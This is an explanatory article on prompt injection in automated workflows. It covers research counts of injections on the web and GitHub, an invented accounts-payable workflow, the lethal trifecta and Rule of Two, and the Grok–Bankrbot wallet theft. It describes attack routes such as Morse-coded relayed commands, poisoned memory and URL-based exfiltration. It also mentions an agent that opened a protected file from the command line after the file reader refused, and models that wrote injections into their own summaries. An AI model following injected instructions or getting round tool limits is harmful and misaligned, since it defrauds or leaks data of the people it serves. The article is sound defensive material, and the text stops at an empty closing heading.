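# Prompt injection in automated workflows: process corruption, fraud and deceptive output, and how to catch them

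## What prompt injection is and why automated workflows are exposed

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. The text can be anywhere the model reads, such as a chat box, a web page, an email or the small print of an invoice. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, predict what text should follow the text they have received. Companies use them to sort mail, screen job applications, summarise documents and prepare payments, and all of these jobs involve reading material that outsiders wrote. If that material contains instructions, the model may follow them.

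*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's system. The developer instructs the model to score each CV against the job requirements, and the software adds the candidate's CV after this instruction. The CV is meant to supply only facts for the model to weigh, but one candidate has included a hidden line telling the model to approve the application.

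### One sequence of text

A developer who builds an application on a language model gives the model standing instructions, usually called the system prompt. The user adds a request. The application may then fetch more material, such as search results, an attached file or a customer's record. The software joins these pieces into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments the model processes. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats.

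Developers use markers to show where the user's request and retrieved material begin in the sequence, and model makers train their models to rank these parts. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and retrieved material should inform the answer without directing it. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label. Training makes a model more likely to respect them, but its architecture doesn't guarantee that it will.

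In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that how a passage sounds can outweigh its label in a model's internal activity. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under five different labels (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, and output from a tool) and trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Since the words were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then gave the models text that sounded like a user but was labeled as tool output. In three of the models, the classifiers put the probability that this was user text at 79% to 88%, and the probability that it was tool output, the correct answer, at only 9% to 18%.

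Ye and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make a model leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the system followed the injected instruction) rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is only a correlation, and outsiders cannot repeat the test on most commercial models because it requires access to a model's internal activity. Still, it offers a plausible reason why better labelling alone has not ended the problem.

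### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the person using the application types the injected instructions, as in the early cases. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022. That September, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, followed instructions in the text it was supposed to translate. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), where he pointed out that developers were already building products by joining a fixed prompt to whatever a user typed. Within the week, Twitter users got a recruitment startup's automatic bot to make threats against the president. This embarrassed the startup, but the bot could not do anything beyond producing text.

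In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the model is likely to read later, such as a web page, email or invoice, and needs no direct access to the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and the researchers' own test applications. The paper argued that injected text could steal data, promote scams, falsify summaries, or spread from one email assistant to the next. The demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often anyone tried them.

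The more recent *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the offence in terms of authority, saying that permission to publish content that an agent will read does not carry authority to direct the agent. For example, a supplier's right to send a customer an invoice does not include a right to tell the customer's payment system what to do with it.

Injection can happen by accident. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a series of posts, describes a chatbot that answered questions by searching the documentation of one of Willison's programs. Someone asked it about the meaning of life. The documentation had nothing on the subject, but the search always returned the nearest match. In this case that was a sample prompt asking a model to play a witty gerbil, so the chatbot answered as a gerbil.

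The software around the model determines what an injected instruction can do. A pipeline is a fixed sequence of automated steps. The model reads, classifies or writes something at one or more of these steps, and ordinary code decides what happens next. An agent is a language model that chooses actions, often over many steps, and carries them out through tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a request, such as to send an email or make a payment, and outside software carries it out.

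The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, notes that designers give agents "triggers", which are conditions for acting, and that some agents create other agents to do parts of a job. An arriving email can be a trigger, which lets a stranger decide when the agent runs as well as what it reads.

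A workflow is hijacked when its actions or output follow an injected instruction. This can happen even if the workflow doesn't contain an agent. In David C's example, the recruiter's system only produces a score, but that score determines who gets an interview.

### Jailbreaking, and fraudsters with their own models

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which a user gets around a model's built-in rules to obtain forbidden output, such as instructions for a weapon. Willison uses the term only for attacks on applications that join trusted text to untrusted text. The attacker wants the application to misuse its access to somebody else's data or tools, and each action it takes may look ordinary.

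The difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters to anyone buying protection, because a detector trained on jailbreaks may stop a request for napalm recipes but let through a polite request to forward the latest sales figures. The second request contains nothing offensive and is an attack only because of who wrote it. The categories do overlap, since many chat products state their safety rules in the system prompt, where injection can override them, and jailbreaking techniques can defeat some of the models that companies use to detect injection.

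A fraudster who asks their own model for a convincing phishing email has injected nothing, because the model is serving its operator and the target is a human reader. Greshake and colleagues noted that earlier work had already shown models writing such scams. They added the prospect of an attacker taking over an application that the victim trusts. A forged invoice can fool a clerk in an office with no AI, but hidden instructions for a model work only if a model reads the invoice. One document can attempt both, so offices that automate invoice reading have reason to keep their ordinary checks.

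### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to give commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it, and may be able to read or destroy everything stored there.

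Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database then treats the text as a value to store or look up, never as part of the command, whatever the text contains.

In September 2022 Willison hoped for something similar, with one field for the developer's instructions and others for data, which the model would treat differently. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a version of GPT-3 with separate instruction and input fields, and that injection still worked through the input field. Four days after the first post, Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, admitted knowing how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but having no idea how to beat this one reliably. By April 2023 Willison had added a note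 that separate fields looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with the current architecture.

David C, writing for the NCSC in December 2025, explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database engine carries out instructions but only stores data or uses it in queries, so a programmer can keep the two apart. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to prioritise instructions, marking passages as data, and searching for suspicious content, but these measures do not create a separation within the model itself. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and advises organisations to manage the remaining risk. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

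This argument rests on how present models work and does not prove that no future design could do better. How far training and screening can reduce successful attacks has to be measured. Today, a team that finds an SQL injection flaw can repair it, whereas a team that adds a prompt injection filter has only made successful attacks less likely and still has to consider what happens when the filter misses one.

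David C thinks the history of SQL injection is instructive. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but most of those sites had not yet protected themselves. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Generative AI is now going into most applications, and the worry is that the same thing will happen.

### The confused deputy

The confused deputy, an older idea from security engineering, fits better. A confused deputy is a system with legitimate permissions that acts for someone who lacks them. It is like a clerk who rightfully holds the key to the cash box but pays anyone who presents an official-looking note, without checking whether that person has any right to the money.

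In conventional software, programmers can correct this by making the system check who each request is made for. A language model cannot make that check reliably, because instructions from its operator and from strangers reach it in the same sequence of tokens. David C calls such a model "inherently confusable" and concludes that, at worst, an injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the model's tools could do. An organisation can therefore make a first estimate of its exposure by listing those tools and considering what a stranger could do with them.

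The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement case. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, when the agent goes live. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. These actions trigger no alerts, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action under its own identity. An attacker could instead try to exploit the same permissions by placing an injected instruction in a supplier's email.

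### An invented accounts-payable workflow

The company in this example is invented. It receives 10,000 messages a month from suppliers at a shared email address, and it has automated most of the work of paying them:

1. Each new message triggers the workflow. A model classifies it as an invoice, a question, a change of supplier details, or something else.
2. From each invoice, the model extracts the supplier's name, the invoice and order numbers, the amount and the bank account.
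3. An agent matches the invoice to a purchase order. If the figures disagree, it searches earlier correspondence and may email the supplier.
4. The agent writes a payment proposal into the finance system, with a short reason for paying.
5. A member of the finance team approves the day's proposals, and the bank software pays them.

A pipeline handles steps 1 and 2, and an agent handles steps 3 and 4. The agent can read the mailbox, the orders and the supplier records, send email from the company's address, and create payment proposals, but it cannot release money. Every supplier message is untrusted content, meaning that someone outside the organisation could have written or altered it. That includes mail from honest suppliers, since a criminal may have broken into a supplier's account.

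Automation changes what one bad message can do here, mainly because nobody reads the mail any more. At two minutes each, reading 10,000 messages a month would take a clerk about 333 hours, roughly the working time of two people, and the system is meant to save those hours. But a clerk would probably have noticed a paragraph addressed to a computer. The person at step 5 sees a supplier, an amount and the agent's reason for paying. If an injected instruction has shaped that reason, the approver is relying on the attacker's account of the invoice. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that people might rely too much on models even though models are an easily manipulated layer between people and information.

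Each step also uses the previous step's output. If an injected instruction makes the model extract the wrong bank account number at step 2, step 3 receives that number as an ordinary field in a record. Nothing shows that an attacker chose it unless the company keeps provenance, a record of where each piece of content came from and what it influenced. The Australian Signals Directorate lists this kind of spread, from one compromised component to later steps, among the risks that make agents harder to secure than traditional systems.

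The same text can also reach other models within the company. If the company copies its invoices to an archive that staff search with a chatbot, and to a tool that summarises spending for managers, one attachment passes through three models with different permissions. The sender can also send it to a hundred other companies at almost no extra cost, and can send the same company a revised version the next day.

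## How common the attempts are on the public web

Prompt injection attempts are easiest to count on the public web, because researchers can download billions of pages from Common Crawl, an archive that publishes a new snapshot of the web each month. In 2026, two teams reported searching the archive. Both found plenty of text addressed to AI systems but very few attempts to steal anything.

### Google's search

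For *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, Google searched several snapshots of two to three billion pages each. A plain search for phrases typical of injections returned mostly research papers, teaching material and security articles, which quote injections to explain them. Google therefore used pattern matching to pick out candidate pages, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the surrounding document, and then had people review the results.

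Most of what remained was pranks (such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone), advice on how to summarise the page, promotion of the site's own business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others told the agent to delete the files on its user's machine. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work. It also saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

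The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand, and three months is a short time for judging a trend. Google still expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more and attackers are automating their work.

### A count, and who placed the text

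For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). In Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million, on only 285 hosts. They then looked for more examples through Censys and Shodan, two search engines that index internet servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The larger figures are useful for describing injections, but the Common Crawl figures are a better guide to how common they are because the researchers used Censys and Shodan specifically to find more.

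Most of the text was copied. Khodayari and colleagues grouped near-identical wordings into 363 templates, and 54 templates covered 95% of the instances. One template accounted for 3,504 instances. The search probably exaggerates this repetition because it started from known phrases, which made it more likely to find copies than new wordings.

In 78.4% of instances, the text was in content that the site's operator controlled. Another 20.1% were in material other people had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and 1.4% came from user interactions. The table lists the purposes that Khodayari and colleagues identified. One instance can have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

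| Purpose | Instances | Hosts | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Make it produce nonsense |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | 1,795 | Forbid reuse of personal information or copyrighted text |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Make an automated visitor give itself away, for example in a form |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Replace the model's task for no evident reason |
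| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Promote a product, a source or a job candidate |
| Stealing information | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or other secrets |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but nearly all of it (8,469 instances) consists of instructions to produce garbage output, aimed mainly at programs that copy websites in bulk. Site owners who want to spoil the copied data may well regard this as self-defence. Only 157 instances contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database.

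The injections also tended to persist. The researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and 65.8% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection. This is more consistent with notices that site owners leave up than with short-lived scams. But the researchers started from pages that had an injection in October 2025, so they would have missed scam pages that disappeared before then.

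### What security companies found

In *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached the more alarming conclusion that indirect injection is "no longer merely theoretical but is being actively weaponized". Its evidence was telemetry, the data that the company's monitoring collects.

The most common intent in that data was making the model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The description of Unit 42's chart gives 5.5% for moderation, but 9.5% must be right because only 9.5% puts moderation third and brings the chart's total close to 100%. Keeping AI systems away from a page and pushing malicious sites up in AI recommendations each made up 8.1%, and unauthorised transactions made up 6.2%.

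Unit 42 did not publish the number of pages behind these percentages. It also rated severity by the action requested, because it had little information about which injections succeed. An instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if it is a prank on a personal site that no agent with database access will ever read. The three categories most plausibly tied to fraud (moderation, recommendations and transactions) total 23.8%. They include a scam advertisement with hidden instructions for AI ad reviewers, though Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a reviewer in actual use.

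In April 2026 Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, described ten injections that the security company Forcepoint had found by searching for four well-known phrases. Two sought money, one through a $5,000 payment and the other through a donation. The others aimed to:

- obtain an API key, which is a password that one program uses with another;
- delete files;
- send an agent to a site's administration page;
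- send readers to the site;
- promote the site's author;
- stop the AI answering (two cases);
- force a particular output.

Sewani took the shared wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. People copying a popular joke would produce the same shared wording, and Khodayari and colleagues, with far more data, found no evidence of coordination. Some of the ten may not be attacks. The text with the request for an API key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking competition, so the page may be a puzzle. The code of another page labels it as AI humour. Sewani thinks the label is cover in case someone inspects the code, but it may be accurate. The site with the request for $5,000 is also on Unit 42's list, so the two reports are not entirely independent evidence.

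Zscaler, another security company, has a stronger case. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes malicious sites that impersonate legitimate services and use injections to steer agents. Infosecurity Magazine's July 2026 article of the same title reports two campaigns. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first pushed their sites up the search results so that agents were more likely to find them, which suggests they weren't pranksters.

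### Weaponised, or mostly pranks?

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Zscaler's two cases and the scam advertisement are enough to show that some criminals are using injection as a weapon. Large searches are better evidence than lists of striking examples for whether most injections are pranks, because that is a question of proportion. Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler sell protection against these attacks, and Google sells the AI systems that attackers would target, so all four have a commercial interest in the findings.

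Attacks also appear to be rare on GitHub, the site where programmers share and discuss code. Anyone with an account can write text there that a project's AI agents will read. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, scanned 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for text hidden from human readers, which let them find injections in any wording. They confirmed 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI. Only 43 of these were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items scanned, and two thirds were instructions from projects to their own agents.

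The 43 attacks were more purposeful than most of what the web searches found. In 24 of them the attacker addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and in 19 the attacker tried to steal the agent's secrets, such as access credentials. In nine, the attacker named the agent's real tools or output fields, so they must have read how the project's workflow was set up. The low numbers are therefore weak evidence of safety for an organisation whose agents are worth that effort.

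Nakibly and Babo's counts are also easy to misread. An AI classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but human reviewers agreed on only 32. Between June and September 2026, the rate of hidden text meant for AI more than doubled, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new bug reports and proposed changes, while attacks fell from 15 to 4, although 11 of June's came from a single account. A rise in injections therefore doesn't necessarily mean a rise in attacks. Google's 32%, by contrast, applies only to the malicious category.

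### Why an attempt is not a success

An injection on a web page works only if an AI system reads the page, the injected text survives processing, and the model follows it. If the attacker wants a payment, the model also needs a tool that can make one, and the payment must get past any later checks.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow these injections. They picked 100 different injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise one page containing each. Every model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML (the code behind the page), the server's complete response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser shows it. The researchers checked all 5,200 answers by hand and found that the models had followed the injection in 81 of them, or 1.6%.

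Models complied most often when they read the page as plain text, in 3.9% of trials overall and 8% for small models. When the page's structure was kept, they complied in 1.1% of trials with HTML or snapshots and 0.2% with complete server responses. Khodayari and colleagues think the structure helps because it shows the model that a passage was hidden, whereas in plain text the passage looks like the rest of the page. If so, a workflow that removes formatting before the model reads a page also removes evidence that could help the model resist the injection.

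But part of the difference arose because HTML and complete responses were too long for some models to process. Errors occurred in 20.3% of the HTML trials and 25.8% of the complete-response trials, and models could not follow the injected instructions in those trials. Snapshots are the fairer comparison with plain text because they caused errors in only 3.5% of trials, and their compliance rate was still just 1.1%.

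Commercial models flagged the injection in about a quarter of their trials, and small models did so in about one in twenty. In six trials, a model identified the injected instruction but still followed it.

These rates come from one simple task. The models had no tools, so the trials did not test whether an agent would have sent money or deleted anything. The 100 injections were also mostly crude, and none was written for these models. When Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 GitHub attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. They also cite controlled tests in which researchers hijacked AI coding editors in up to 84% of attempts. The low rate on the web therefore reflects who has been attacking so far as much as how well the models resist.

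### What the searches could not see

Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google has set social media aside for a separate study. Private documents and email are not on the public web. A malicious site can also show its injection only to AI agents and give an archive's crawler a harmless page.

Both teams relied on known patterns to find injections in the pages they had. Khodayari and colleagues warn that their method can miss unfamiliar wordings, disguised text and languages other than English, and that it does not look inside images. They call their result a lower bound, but it covers injections of every kind, including the jokes and copyright notices, and the number of attacks among them could be far smaller. Their snapshot is from October 2025, before most of the reports described here.

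Injections can be much more common where people have reason to expect an AI reader. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, cites a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of 196,682 résumés. That is more than a thousand times the rate for web pages.

Criminals are also taking an interest in private channels. *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by the email security company Proofpoint, describes tools sold on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain injections. Some of the samples are designed to make an office's mail assistant send out spreadsheets or financial data. An invitation can reach the victim's calendar before the victim has accepted it, and an assistant may summarise it there.

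Proofpoint calls these methods "still experimental" and had not seen criminals use hidden instructions in email regularly or on a large scale. It doubted that one tool's PDF would work, because an agent might never read the part of the file that held the instruction. It guesses that most criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people is still profitable. Further reports followed in August, but one of them, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), relies on Proofpoint's findings and reports no separate sighting. An advertisement for a tool also doesn't show that anyone has bought it or that it works.

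The published rates give almost no guidance to the invented accounts-payable company, which receives 10,000 supplier messages a month. If its mail resembled the public web, about one message a year would contain an injection, probably a harmless one. If its mail resembled the résumés, about 100 messages a month would contain one. Supplier mail may resemble neither, so the company would learn more by searching a few months of its own messages.

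## Tracing how outside text reaches an automated action

Searching old mail can tell a company whether anyone has tried to inject instructions. It cannot tell the company what would have happened if the model had followed them. For that, someone has to trace how a stranger's words could reach an action, such as a payment, an email or a change to a record. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, advises teams to begin with an inventory and a map of the workflow while they are still designing it. The map starts with four lists, in this order:

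1. Every input an outsider can write to.
2. Every tool and permission the system has.
3. Everything that starts the workflow.
4. Every handover, meaning a point where one system's output becomes another system's command.

The team then traces each path from an input to an action.

### Inputs, including the internal ones

In the invented accounts-payable company, the mailbox is the obvious source of outside text. The supplier records are easier to miss because they are in the company's own database, but suppliers provided much of their content, such as trading names and contact details. Suppliers also wrote much of the old correspondence that the agent searches when figures disagree.

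A flaw called ForcedLeak shows how an internal record can carry a stranger's text. Sasi Levi and Noma Security reported it in 2025 in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, as Willison describes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Salesforce's customers can put a form on their public websites, and the software stores each submission as a sales lead. An attacker could submit instructions through the form. When an employee later asked the agent about that lead, the agent followed the instructions and sent the email addresses of other leads to a server that the researchers controlled.

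Tracing outside text therefore means asking who could have written or altered any part of each source, however long ago, regardless of where the company stores it.

### What the tools can really do

Despite its name, a web search tool can also send data out. Notion, a workplace note-taking product, gave its agent a search tool that also accepted full web addresses. Abi Raghuram showed that instructions in a PDF could make the agent put confidential client data into an address and look up that address, which sent the data to whoever ran the site.

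Willison collects other cases in which a permission allowed more than it appeared to. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval, but those emails could contain images from outside servers, and opening the email could leak data to an attacker. In Google's coding tool Antigravity, the file reader refused to open certain protected files, so the agent opened one from the command line instead, which shows that restricting one tool is not enough if another can do the same job.

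The designers of the accounts-payable agent let it send email so that it could ask suppliers about invoices, but it can send anything it can read to any address. Its permission to create payment proposals lets it set the amount and the account number and write the reason that the approver reads. The list should record what each permission lets the agent do.

### What starts the workflow

A workflow may start when a message arrives, a scheduled job runs, an employee asks a question, or another system produces output. For each trigger, the team should note who can set it off and whether the software checks that it is genuine.

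Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, waits for the user to click before it runs any of nine built-in tasks. The security firm Manifold Security found that the assistant did not check whether the click was real (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Any other extension in the browser could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had turned on the mode that lets Claude act without asking, this happened silently. A map that recorded the trigger as "the user clicks" would therefore have been wrong, although the forged click is not itself prompt injection.

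### Handovers

In the accounts-payable workflow, the extraction step gives the agent an account number, the agent gives the finance system a payment proposal, and the finance system gives the bank software a batch of approved payments. The bank software accepts the batch because it comes from the finance system with valid credentials.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns against relying on credentials alone. A valid credential may let an agent into a system, but it does not show which actions anyone has authorised, so security teams need to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting. For each handover, the map should record who could have determined the content and whose authority the receiving system assumes it carries. If these are different parties, a stranger may be able to act with that authority.

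### Following each path to an action

Tracing backwards is often easier. The team starts with an action, such as a payment, and asks where each detail (the recipient, account, amount and date) came from and who could have changed it on the way.

In the accounts-payable workflow, the account number comes from the invoice. Purchase orders do not usually include the supplier's bank details, and nobody compares the invoice's account number with the one in the supplier record, so a stranger's number can reach the bank even though a person approves every payment.

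The path to the agent's email tool is shorter. A supplier's message reaches the agent, which can send email without approval because the company's only approval gate is in front of payments. An injected instruction could make the agent send out order details or write to a genuine supplier in the company's name. The usual remedies are to remove the agent's permission to send email or to add an approval gate before it sends.

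### Slower paths through stored text

Some injected text has no effect until a later step reads it. Suppose a supplier's email in March contains an instruction to change the account on an invoice. The model at step 1 classifies the email as a question and files it, and does no harm because it has no tools. In June, an invoice from the same supplier does not match its purchase order. An agent that can create payment proposals searches the earlier correspondence and reads the instruction in the March email. Someone who investigated only June's mail would not find the attack.

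Document indexes work in a similar way. Many systems answer a question by searching an index and adding the closest matches to the model's input. A planted document can sit in the index until someone asks a question it matches. A large index offers little protection, because the planted text only has to rank among the closest matches for one question. Straiker, another security vendor, cites research in which five malicious instructions among millions of documents redirected an agent over 90% of the time. The figure comes from a vendor's summary of other people's work, and it doesn't measure a particular company's risk, because an attacker would still need a way to get documents into that company's index. It is still a good reason to include the index on the map.

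Agents may also keep a memory of notes from earlier work, which the software loads into later sessions. If an injected instruction makes an agent record that a supplier has changed banks, later sessions will load that note alongside the company's own facts. Constantin describes four July 2026 attacks on agents, one of which used a poisoned memory.

Long tasks create another kind of stored text. When an agent is about to run out of room for more tokens, the software has it summarise its work and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, discusses an OpenAI report of models in training that wrote injections to themselves in these summaries. An outsider's instruction could also survive in a summary the agent wrote, though no outsider was involved in the cases OpenAI reported.

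Each of these stores should appear on the map twice, once as a place the workflow writes to and once as an input it later reads. The team should trust a store no more than the least trusted person who can get text into it.

### The lethal trifecta

Two published tests can help a team decide which paths to worry about first. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one system:

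- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

When all three are present, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the agent collect the data and send it out. Willison argues that removing one of the three is the only reliable protection, because filters miss some attacks. The route out is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, which limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker.

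The trifecta works well for data theft, but it can miss a fraudulent payment. For example, a shop's refund agent might read only a customer's complaint and mark the refund as approved or refused. The agent has no private data and cannot contact anyone, so it has only one of the three properties. A customer who injects an instruction into the complaint can still get a refund they are not owed. Blocking outbound communication would not prevent this, since no data has to leave. OpenAI warns that in Lockdown Mode an injection can still affect the accuracy of a response.

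Willison (2025) acknowledged this limit in *New prompt injection papers* five months after proposing the trifecta, noting that agents with tools face risks "even nastier" than data theft.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

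- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by editing a record or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties should not run autonomously. It needs at least human approval or another reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that could be hijacked by a spam message. The developer can remove one property by letting the assistant read mail only from trustworthy senders, keeping private data away from it, or letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

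Willison welcomed the addition of the ability to change state as a property, but objected that the original diagram marked every pair of properties as safe. Willison pointed out that untrustworthy inputs combined with the ability to change state can do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems. The company has since changed the diagram's labels.

The refund agent reads untrusted complaints and changes the status of refunds, so it has A and C. If the team counts the refund system as sensitive, the agent also has B and needs supervision. If the team decides B doesn't apply because the agent sees no confidential information, the agent passes with only A and C, though it is just as dangerous. For payment and approval work, it is safer to treat any system that can move money or grant something of value as sensitive.

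The rule can also give false reassurance in four other situations.

**Trusted senders.** Restricting an agent to known suppliers does not reliably remove property A, because a supplier may cheat or a criminal may be using its account.

**Human approval.** The accounts-payable company satisfies the rule by having a person approve each payment. But Meta warns that users may confirm blindly, and Willison quotes an August 2026 Anthropic study of how often they do. In the study, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused. Anthropic used the study to promote its own automatic checker, and finance staff reviewing payments may be more careful than programmers in the middle of a task. Still, an approval step should not count as a reliable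 check until someone has tested it.

**Advice that decides the outcome.** Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer as a less serious result of injection, and the rule does not try to prevent it. But in approval work, the answer may decide the outcome, as the score does in David C's recruitment example.

**Memory between sessions.** The rule counts properties within a session, and Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window, so the model starts without the earlier text. An agent could read untrusted mail in the morning, save a note, and make payments in the afternoon without reading any new mail. Each session might pass when checked separately, but a session that loads such a note still has property A, because the note can carry untrusted text from the mail.

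### Grok and Bankrbot, 4 May 2026

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to people on the social network X. Bankrbot, made by the company Bankr, carries out cryptocurrency commands that people post there in ordinary language. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet.

Grok acquired its wallet in March 2025. According to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025), a user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankrbot created the token. Other users prompted Grok into launching 16 more tokens, and trading fees worth over half a million dollars built up in the wallet. Bankr then stopped its bot from responding to Grok. Its founder, known as Deployer, said that Grok "was not built to responsibly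 manage its own wallet and safeguard its funds".

Nothing was stolen in this episode. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* likewise reports growing fees and no loss, and the OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, classes the episode as a hazard because the news reports described no actual harm.

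The theft came 14 months later. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, an X user posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Grok publicly replied with the decoded text, an instruction for Bankrbot to send tokens to a particular address. Bankrbot followed the instruction and moved 3 billion DRB from Grok's wallet. The recipient soon sold the tokens.

The mapping procedure would have exposed this path before anyone used it. Anyone with an X account could write to Grok. Grok could post public replies, and Bankrbot could make transfers from the wallet. A public post that mentioned Bankrbot was enough to start a transaction. That leaves three handovers:

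| From | To | What passed between them | How the receiver treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger on X | Grok | A message in Morse code | As text to decode |
| Grok | Bankrbot | A public reply containing the decoded instruction | As a command from the wallet's owner |
| Bankrbot | The Base blockchain | A signed transfer of 3 billion DRB | As a valid transaction |

Bankrbot should have refused to act on Grok's reply. The reply came from Grok's account, but a stranger had chosen its content, and nobody at xAI had decided to send money. Because Bankrbot acted on such replies, anyone who could get Grok to repeat a sentence could spend from Grok's wallet.

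CryptoSlate also suggests checking Grok's replies for text that looks like a command. That could have stopped this attack, but xAI would have to know which outside bots read Grok's replies and what each accepts as a command. Bankr only had to know that Grok repeats what strangers ask it to, and Bankr's founder had explained in 2025 why Grok should not control money.

Deployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's bot had a hard-coded block on replies from Grok, to prevent one model from passing an injection to another, but that the developers left it out when they rewrote the agent. Bankr added a stronger block after the theft. A map made before the rewrite would have marked this path as closed, so teams need to trace the paths again whenever they replace a component.

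Neither published test would necessarily have caught the problem. The lethal trifecta does not apply, because the attacker took tokens and no private data. Under the Rule of Two, Grok read untrustworthy input in the form of strangers' posts (A) and replied in public (C). Bankrbot had access to a sensitive system (B) and could change state (C), but it also had A only if its developers recognised Grok's replies as untrustworthy. If they did not, each system passed when assessed alone. Together the two had all three properties, so a team should apply the rule to the whole path from the first input to the final action.

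### Where the accounts of the theft differ

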